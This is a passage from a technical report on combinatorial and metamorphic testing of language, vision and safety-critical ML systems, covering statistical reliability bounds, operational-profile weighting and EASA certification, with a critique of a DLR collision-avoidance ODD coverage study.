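Suppose a company wants to test a chat assistant on four topics, in four languages, with three answer formats and three user roles. These make 144 combinations, but 16 prompts can cover every pair of values. A metamorphic relation could help judge the answers, for example by requiring that the assistant give the same facts in Polish as in English.

No published experiment seems to have used a covering array of this kind, so it is unknown whether one would find more errors than 16 random prompts. Each combination would also need more than one test, as with rainy night pictures. Published experiments use narrower designs, for instance to choose synonyms or order the answers to a multiple-choice question.

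Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, tested the order of answers in 2025. Four answers have 24 possible orders. The researchers used a sequence covering array, a set of orders in which any three answers appear in every possible relative order. There are four ways to choose three answers and six orders for each choice, which makes 24 requirements. Each order of all four answers meets four of them, so six orders are enough if none of them overlap:

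ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1,467 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, each in its original order and in six new orders. A question failed if any new order changed the model's answer. In several cases, at least half of the new orders did.

The rule for failure is so strict that a model that changed its answer at random in 5% of runs would fail 26% of questions (1 − 0.95⁶), even if the order had no effect. The array also covers the answers' relative order but not every position. Answers A and D never appear third in the six new orders or the original order ABCD, so on questions where A or D is correct, the test could miss a model that handles third place badly. Four rotations of the original order would put every answer in every place.

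Wan and Wang provide the most informative evidence because they ran every combination of changes and could see what a smaller set of tests would have missed. They used five types of image change and five types of text change, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations of an image change and a text change per question. Four models gave a total of 2.6 million answers to 1,500 questions and their altered versions. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly under every change applied alone, but got 29% of them wrong under at least one combination. Another, Qwen3-VL, answered 658 correctly under every change applied alone and got 26% of them wrong under at least one combination.

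This supports testing combinations, but pairwise arrays were not the best way to choose them. Wan and Wang treated the two types of change and their two strengths as four factors, and built 64 pairwise arrays of 25 tests. The table shows what share of the affected questions each method found with 25 tests per question:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 43% | 44% |
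| Pairwise arrays (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had caused failures in other models | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays missed more than 40% of the affected questions on average. Each array would have found every question for which a single pair of factor values was enough to cause a failure, so many of these failures must depend on three or four factors. This is some of the most direct evidence that the few-factors finding for ordinary software doesn't hold for learned models, at least with these factors. The effect of strength is hard to interpret, though, because the program made new random edits at each level. A failure at level 3 may be due more to the particular letters changed than to the amount of change.

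The 2024 paper *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* uses combinatorial design for another purpose, to produce new versions of programming tasks so that a code model can't succeed just because the original task was in its training data. The new versions make an accuracy figure more trustworthy, but they don't show that the tasks cover the conditions of use.

### Violation rates and accuracy

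Since Cho and colleagues used labelled data sets, they could compare violations with actual errors. The clearest task for this is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, because the answers can be compared exactly:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 59% | 23% |
| Relation violated | 13% | 6% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding, and the study elsewhere gives the violation rate for this task as 17%, not the 19% implied here. The original answer was right in about 72% of the pairs that satisfied the relation and 68% of those that violated it. Passing the metamorphic test was therefore almost no evidence that the model had answered the original question correctly. A model that misunderstands a sentence will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way.

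Violation rates also do not reliably rank models by accuracy. Across all four tasks, Llama and Hermes 2 were wrong on the same share of original texts, about 36%, but Hermes 2 violated more relations. For paraphrases, the three models were wrong on about 31% of the originals and violated the relation in 17% of pairs. If every text had exactly one correct answer, the bounds derived earlier would put the error rate on the paraphrases between 14% and 48%.

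The tests did find errors that the original labels could not reveal. In 13% of the pairs in the table, the model's original answer was right but the test found a violation, which usually means the model got the changed text wrong. Cho and colleagues describe finding such errors without human labour as a benefit. That is true for unlabelled text, but where labels exist, copying them to changed texts with the same meaning would reveal the same errors.

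### Older models and actual use

Most of these results describe models that developers have since replaced:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-4 (November 2023), Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 2 |
| Hyun and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Karanam and Bhargav | DistilBERT |
| Wan and Wang | BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B |

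Two papers from 2026, *From Untestable to Testable* and *LLMORPH*, present the work of Cho and colleagues again with the same three models. None of the studies repeats its tests on the leading models of 2026, so the 18% rate can't be applied to current models. Newer models may well violate fewer relations, but confirming that would require running the tests on them.

Retesting would not make the relations representative of actual use. Cho and colleagues chose relations for reasons such as earlier use in research and ease of understanding, and their average is not weighted by how often each change occurs in real messages. For example, customers often make typing errors but rarely write "m33t". The texts also came from public data sets that the models had probably seen in training. Cho and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes answered heavily damaged texts suspiciously well, so the violation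 rate could be higher on a company's own documents.

The failure rate also depends on whether questions or individual tests are counted. Wan and Wang found that 29% of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly under each change alone failed under at least one combination of changes, but only 0.5% of the individual combined tests on those questions failed. A user normally sends one version of a question, not 400, so 0.5% would be closer to that user's experience if all the combinations were equally common. The 29% is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying different versions until one works. A company could estimate the rate for ordinary users by measuring how often each kind of variation occurs in a random sample of real messages and weighting the violation rates accordingly.

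## From test results to a failure probability

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, an assessor needs to know how often each condition occurs and whether each output is right. Neither method yields a failure probability by itself, however many tests pass, because combinatorial testing does not measure how often conditions occur and metamorphic testing does not establish which outputs are right.

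Counting the faults that testers find doesn't help much either. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which is meant to find failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. He cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, make a similar point about robustness testing, where much of the effort may go to inputs that will hardly ever occur in use.

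### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations it meets. If a tester draws n situations independently from the operational profile, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, the tester would have seen a failure at least 95% of the time. Showing that p is below 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If some tests fail, it takes more:

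| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on p | Tests needed for 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The covering array with 13 tests for ten two-valued factors is far too small for a claim like this. If its tests were random draws and all 13 passed, the exact bound would still be about 21%. The tests are not random draws, so the results don't support even that bound. Nearly all use could involve just one of the 1,011 configurations that the array leaves out, and the system could fail on it every time.

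The assessor also has to decide what counts as one test. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 10⁻³ per picture means 36 errors an hour. For an emergency-braking system, a sensible unit is one encounter with a pedestrian. The camera takes 3,000 pictures in five minutes, but 3,000 encounters would take a long time to collect.

After a failure, developers usually fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the earlier tests, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under the simple bound above, which approach is more conservative depends on when the failure occurs. If test 100 fails, keeping the record leaves about 4,600 tests to run,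 compared with 3,000 for a fresh start. If test 2,500 fails, a fresh start requires more tests than keeping the record.

A fix can also make the software worse. This is a particular worry with a neural network, because retraining it on the failing pictures can change its behaviour on all the others. The old test results may therefore not hold for the retrained model.

### Very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are much stricter than 10⁻³. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

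In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. The expected wait for a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish a failure probability this low for life-critical real-time software.

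They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 1.32 years. A driving system doesn't qualify because it processes many images a second.

How much redundancy helps with this problem depends on how independently the redundant parts fail. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, the system fails only when at least two of them fail together, and it processes one input a second. The system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as 10⁻² if they don't. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. A car's camera and radar may not fail independently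 either, since heavy rain could affect both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an assessor who starts with no information, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

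t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The assessor would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without a failure to reach an even chance of it surviving another 10⁹. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million must essentially have believed that claim before testing began.

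Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question and found their basic message still valid. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheap computing now makes very large simulated test campaigns possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right. A million simulated drives without a crash would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of a crash per drive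 in the simulator. If one in a thousand of those drives would end in a crash on a real road, the real probability would be more than 300 times that bound.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Testing can support more modest claims, since demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 tests.

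### Weighting by the conditions of use

The 3/n bound needs tests in the same proportions as real use, which a combinatorial selection deliberately avoids. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 1% of pictures taken on clear days and 20% of pictures taken on rainy nights. Its overall error rate depends on how common the two conditions are:

| | Clear days | Rainy nights | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
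| Actual use | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Test set with equal shares | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Use with the frequencies swapped | 10% | 90% | 18.1% |

The balanced test set overstates the error in the first kind of use by a factor of more than three. If the detector is used mainly on rainy nights, the same test set understates the error, so a test set full of difficult conditions is not necessarily a cautious choice.

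The repair is to estimate the error rate separately for each condition and weight it by the operational profile. If wᵢ is the share of use in condition i and eᵢ is the error rate there, the error rate in use is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose the tester checks 500 pictures in each condition and finds 5 errors on clear days and 100 on rainy nights. The weighted estimate is 2.9%, with an approximate 95% interval of 2.0% to 3.8%. A thousand pictures drawn at random from the profile would give a slightly wider interval, 1.9% to 3.9%. A balanced test set can therefore support the estimate, as long as the tester reweights the results and the pictures in each condition are typical of it. Zhao makes the same point about tests designed to find failures, which can support a reliability estimate if the analysis corrects for how often each test case occurs in use.

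An ordinary covering array has too few tests to estimate a failure probability by weighting each result by how often its combination occurs. The nine scenes that cover every pair of light, weather and distance values leave 18 of the 27 full combinations untested, and weighting can't supply the missing results. Weighting by pairs doesn't work either, because each scene contains three pairs, such as night and rain, night and near, and rain and near, so the frequencies of all the pairs add up to 300%. The tester could weight the nine combinations of light and weather alone, but would then need enough pictures of each combination, with distances in their real proportions, to estimate its error rate.

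When no test fails, a weighted version of the 3/n bound shows what a balanced selection costs. Let nᵢ be the number of independent tests in condition i. The passes are consistent with a high failure rate only where there are few tests, and such a failure rate does most damage where there is a lot of use. The worst case therefore puts all the failures in the condition with the largest ratio of use to tests, which gives

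upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

The next table compares two ways of dividing 3,000 tests:

| Clear-day tests | Rainy-night tests | Bound if rainy nights are 10% of use | Bound if they are 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 300 | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.18% | 0.18% |

Dividing the tests in proportion to use gives the ordinary 3/n bound, but only if the tester has the proportions right. Running the same number of tests in each condition gives a somewhat weaker bound that is much less sensitive to errors in those proportions. This advantage of balanced testing depends on having many tests in every condition. If a condition has no tests, the bound can't be lower than that condition's share of use.

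### When the profile is unknown or changes

Often nobody knows the operational profile, especially before a system goes into use. The pedestrian detector's error rate is then between 1% and 20%, because a weighted average can't be better than the best condition or worse than the worst. If 20% would be acceptable, the assessor doesn't need the profile. Otherwise, someone has to collect data on how the system is used.

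*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems that combine several language models, treats each condition's share of use as an interval. If m of M logged cases fall in a condition, the interval runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the weight of the prior belief. With s = 2, one rainy night in ten logged trips gives a share of 8% to 25%, which puts the detector's error rate between 2.6% and 5.8%. Ten rainy nights in 100 trips narrow the error rate to between 2.9% and 3.2%.

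The second range is too narrow for a safety claim, because the interval allows only for different prior beliefs and not for chance variation in which trips were logged. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ten rainy-night trips in 100 is 4.9% to 17.6%, which puts the error rate between 1.9% and 4.3%.

Logging conditions at least takes less work than testing, because a car can record the time and whether its wipers are on without anyone labelling pedestrians. The company can then update the weights when use changes. If rainy nights rise from 10% to 30% of use in winter, the company can calculate without new tests that the detector's error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%.

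The calculation assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same. If the summer tests took place in drizzle and winter brings heavy rain, "rainy night" no longer describes the same conditions, and 20% may be much too low. New weights can't correct that, so the company would need new tests or finer weather categories.

### Follow-ups from the same source

The 3/n bound can be misleading for metamorphic tests, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Suppose a tester takes 100 labelled pictures and makes 20 altered versions of each. If the detector is right on all 2,000 altered pictures, applying the bound would give an error rate below 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

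But 20 versions of one picture show the same pedestrian on the same street, so the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two versions of the same picture. If the overall error rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5, then once the detector fails on one version, it has about a 52% chance of failing on another. For k versions of each picture, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate is

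total tests / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2,000/10.5, or about 190. The bound is then about 1.6%, ten times as high as the naive one. Making more versions hardly helps, while using more source pictures helps a great deal:

| Source pictures | Versions of each | Total tests | Equivalent independent tests (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
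| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 199 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The 1.6% figure is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, and if no test fails, the results contain no information about ρ. A safer method is to count each source picture as one test that fails if any of its versions fails. With 100 sources and no failures, the bound is then 3%, whatever the correlation.

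*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers another method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. The assessor states how confident they are that the results are positively or negatively correlated, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

All of these bounds assume that someone has checked the outputs against labels. If the tester knows only that the 20 outputs agree with one another, even 2,000 independent sources would bound only the violation rate. The altered pictures would also have to occur in the same proportions as in use, and few testers use weather records to decide how often to apply a fog filter.

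### Reliability models for neural networks

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to combine robustness tests with an operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the model gets wrong, and weight each share by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. The calculation is the same weighted sum as for clear days and rainy nights, but with thousands of small conditions instead of two large ones.

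The method takes four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should contain only one correct label.
2. Estimate how often use falls in each cell by smoothing the density of the available data.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use and add up the results.

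The third step resembles a metamorphic test, but it uses the label of a nearby example as the correct answer for the whole cell. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell therefore fails.

Zhao and colleagues list six assumptions behind the method. The most demanding are that the data set has the same proportions as actual use, that inputs are evenly spread within each cell, and that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They admit that the first often fails, because developers usually collect balanced training data. They tried the method on three artificial sets of points in a square and two standard picture collections:

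| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main artificial example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The weighting cuts the estimate for the digits by about two thirds. The first two rows are worrying because, with sparse data, the new method's estimate is almost ten times lower than the ordinary test error. If the test data have the same proportions as in use, that test error already estimates the failure probability.

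Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the models' robustness. Another likely reason is that the method treats the model's most common answer as correct in cells with no labelled example, so a model that is wrong throughout such a cell receives an error rate of zero. Unlabelled metamorphic tests have the same main weakness. This assumption would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which probably leave most cells empty, and smallest for the dense data.

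The published upper bounds also look too low. For the main example, the stated variance of 0.000004 and the paper's formula give a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.88%, but the paper reports 0.49%. The reported figure fits only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

Pictures produce too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress the pictures into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that space into cells, and tested only the most common ones. Even so, testing 23,000 cells for the colour pictures at 6.74 seconds each would take about 43 hours. Zhao and colleagues report no upper bounds for the picture collections. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead test a random sample of small regions around existing pictures. Their method adds a seventh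 assumption, that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty and the errors in the other estimates are small enough to ignore.

The higher estimates for pictures may not reflect actual use either, because the method changes pixels at random, while real pictures vary with conditions such as light and weather. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the changes within a cell should follow natural variation. Metamorphic relations that imitate rain or dusk could supply such changes, if someone measured how often each condition occurs.

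Researchers have since extended the approach to language models. As Zhao describes it, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, with tasks drawn independently from the operational profile. An assistant that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). But real tasks often depend on one another, for instance because an early mistake stays in the conversation. Users of the same assistant can also differ in their operational profiles and in what they count as a failure, so Zhao argues that each reliability claim should state whom it covers. His 2026 paper sets out a research plan, and he says the approach has yet to be tested as a whole.

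### Test results as prior evidence

If 3,000 representative tests are too expensive, earlier evidence might reduce the number needed. Good results from combinatorial or metamorphic tests could justify a more favourable Bayesian prior, which the representative tests then update. Dong and colleagues see their estimates as a source of such prior knowledge.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly claim to have one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, an assessor might state only 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

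*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) has the assessor state a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal g, which is usually stricter than the rate b that they need to show. In the worst case, the failure rate is either exactly g or just above b. After n independent tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

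For a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a claim of 10⁻³, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of tests:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

A prior confidence of 80% saves over 40% of the 3,000 tests, but a prior confidence of 50% saves none. The goal also has to be stricter than the claim. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the rate is below 10⁻³, and 10⁻³ is also the claim, no number of passed tests will raise their worst-case confidence. The true rate could be just above 10⁻³, and tests can't distinguish that from a rate just below it.

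The 80% is difficult to justify because no formula turns complete pairwise coverage or a violation rate of 2% into a probability that a detector meets its goal. A track record could help. Littlewood and Strigini give the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability that a development method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, with no prior information. If three earlier detectors passed the same tests and all later met the goal in use, this gives 4/5, or 80%. But the formula applies only if the new detector is like the other three, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. The assessor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by using one set of pictures both to set the prior and to update it.

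Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied classifiers that decide whether a car should intervene, for instance by braking. Such a classifier can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They found that if the log records failures but not their type, the assessment can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

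Metamorphic tests often produce records of this kind, because a violation alone doesn't show which output is wrong. Someone has to look at the pictures before the result can be counted as a missed danger or a false alarm in such an assessment.

Records from real driving also don't show what would have happened if the car had not braked, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome from data recorded before the car braked, but the result depends on the analysts' model of how the car and other road users would have moved.

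## Use in safety cases and certification

A safety case has to persuade someone who did not build the system, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. Europe's aviation regulator has listed what it expects to see for machine learning, and one item is close to pairwise testing. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried to turn that list into a procedure.

### What EASA asks for

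The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It lists objectives that an applicant for approval should meet, and suggests ways to meet many of them. Six of the objectives are relevant here:

| Objective | What the applicant should show | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | The data meet their requirements, including completeness and representativeness | Combinatorial coverage, for completeness only |
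| DM-08 | The test data cover the whole ODD | Combinatorial coverage |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable when its inputs fluctuate, for instance from sensor noise | Metamorphic testing |
| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog | Both |
| LM-16 | The checks on the trained model are complete, including all pairs of ODD parameters | Pairwise testing |
| IMP-12 | The same for the finished component | Pairwise testing |

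The last column is an interpretation, since EASA describes these objectives without naming either method.

For LM-16, EASA expects an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" (this report calls parameters factors). The phrase has at least two possible meanings. Every pair of values may have to occur somewhere in the tests, in which case nine labelled pictures would be enough for the pedestrian detector's three factors. Or the applicant may have to report the model's performance for each pair, such as night and rain, which takes many pictures per pair. The second reading fits the words "evaluation of the trained model performance" better. Under that reading, the nine-scene array has a weakness, because each pair occurs in only one scene and the result for rainy nights would come from pedestrians at a single distance.

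EASA is more specific about completeness in DM-07. It suggests dividing the ODD into boxes by splitting each parameter's range into intervals, then counting the data points in each box. The applicant chooses the size of the boxes, and EASA sets no minimum count. It expects most assessments to need several methods and considerable expert judgement. It also warns that simple parameters may describe images too shallowly, because nobody can list every possible background.

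The stability objective also leaves the acceptable level to the applicant, but it requires the disturbance to be representative of the ODD. A tester therefore can't pass a model by adding noise much weaker than the camera produces, and a violation caused by noise that no camera produces would matter little. Most published experiments don't attempt to tie the metamorphic test to the conditions of use in this way.

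None of this replaces ordinary performance measurement. EASA separately asks for an evaluation on independent test data and for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One classical bound on the difference is

√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With a million examples, a complexity of 10,000 and δ at 5%, the bound is 0.23. A model with a 1% training error could then have an error of up to 24% in use. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds that depend on a large separate test set instead.

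### Which documents are binding

EASA says in the foreword that the concept paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, and in the introduction that it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to the paper in an individual certification project.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its notice of proposed amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA or the European Commission adopts it.

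SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). The page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG 114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

Other industries have guidance and voluntary standards. AMLAS, from the University of York, describes step by step how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component, and the SMIRK safety case follows it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves developers to choose and justify their tests. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and has a lower status than a full ISO standard. Only ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, names both combinatorial and metamorphic testing, and it offers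 guidelines without imposing requirements. None of the four is law in itself, but a regulator or customer can insist on it.

### Covering the ODD of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to turn EASA's request for completeness into a calculation. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. They treated its five inputs as the ODD and divided each into bins:

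| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible advisories | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations, which the paper calls states. Fixing the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory leaves 192,000. Two constraints then cut this to 76,416. The first removes altitudes from which the aircraft could not get within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in the time left. The second removes states in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically.

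Stefani and colleagues require at least one test in every remaining state. This is stricter than LM-16, which is limited to pairs. They write that EASA's guidelines "mandate" a demonstration of complete coverage, a stronger claim than the foreword of the concept paper supports.

They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows covered 2,001 of the 76,416 states, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can have little variety, since a simulated flight produces many rows that differ only slightly. The program also listed the 74,415 missing states, which the team could turn into new scenarios.

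Before the constraints were applied, the same rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 states. The constraints therefore removed more than two thirds of the states that the data had covered. A likely reason is that the second constraint discards states in which the aircraft is moving away from the intruder, as it would be after following good advice.

### Did the reduction lose anything important?

According to the paper, the method reduces the space by about 60% "while preserving all safety-relevant combinations". The 60% refers only to the last step, from 192,000 to 76,416 states. Fixing the two inputs had already removed 99.7% of the original states, and each remaining state stood for 288 original ones.

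Stefani and colleagues justify fixing the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios, but real intruders climb and descend. Suppose the intruder is 500 feet above the test aircraft and descending at 2,000 feet per minute, while the test aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute. The second constraint treats the test aircraft as moving away because it is below the intruder and descending, but the gap is closing at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two aircraft will be at the same altitude in 20 seconds.

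The first constraint depends on a level intruder too. The paper gives the correction, which is to add the two aircraft's maximum rates together, and it makes a considerable difference:

| Time to closest approach | Largest altitude gap kept, level intruder | Largest gap that could still close, both manoeuvring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 367 feet | 633 feet |
| 10 seconds | 633 feet | 1,167 feet |
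| 20 seconds | 1,167 feet | 1,500 feet (the whole range) |

According to the paper, the previous advisory keeps the system from switching back and forth between advisories. The paper leaves it out because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. This omission is harder to judge, because a system that tells a pilot to climb and a second later to descend has a dangerous fault, and tests that ignore the previous advisory could miss it.

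The second constraint removes dangerous states even when the intruder is flying level. An aircraft 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, five seconds before the closest approach, will descend only another 8 feet by then. The gap will be 58 feet, which is inside the paper's 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. The constraint appears to remove such slow descents, because dropping half of the 32 vertical rates at every altitude and time that passes the first constraint leaves exactly the published total of 76,416.

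The constraint also assumes that the aircraft will keep moving as it does now, but the system under test is designed to change how the aircraft moves. An aircraft 300 feet below the intruder and descending is safe if it keeps descending. If the system wrongly tells the pilot to climb and the aircraft averages 900 feet per minute, it will reach the intruder's altitude in 20 seconds. A tester would surely want to know whether the system gives that advice.

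The claim that the reduction loses no safety-relevant combination is therefore false, even for level intruders. Keeping only the first constraint would leave 152,832 states, a reduction of 20% instead of 60%. This smaller reduction would be sound for level intruders because the first constraint depends on what the aircraft could do, regardless of what it is doing.

### A covering array with all five inputs

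Pairwise testing would let the tester vary the two inputs that Stefani and colleagues fixed. With the original bins, the five inputs have 19,280 pairs of values. Altitude and time alone account for 6,000 of these, and each needs its own test, so a pairwise array has at least 6,000 tests. Covering every 3-way combination takes at least 192,000 tests. This is coincidentally the same as the number of states left after Stefani and colleagues fixed the two inputs, but the 3-way array would vary all five.

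Stopping at pairs would be a mistake here, even though LM-16 does. Whether two aircraft collide depends on altitude, both vertical rates and time together, so a pairwise array could contain very few near misses. A tester could add a calculated factor, the altitude gap expected at closest approach, and divide it into values such as "under 100 feet" and "100 to 300 feet". The array would then have to combine each expected gap with every previous advisory and every time to closest approach. This uses the same knowledge of flight as the DLR constraints, but to add dangerous cases instead of removing supposedly harmless ones.

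Both approaches depend on how the bins are chosen. A DLR state spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second, and a single test anywhere inside it counts as coverage, even though the network's advice could change within those limits. Stefani and colleagues recommend smaller bins where small differences matter more for safety, but they used equal bins in this demonstration. Their method also requires inputs with a natural order, so it could handle the distance to a pedestrian but not the type of clothing, which an ordinary covering array handles easily.

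### Whether the data resemble actual use

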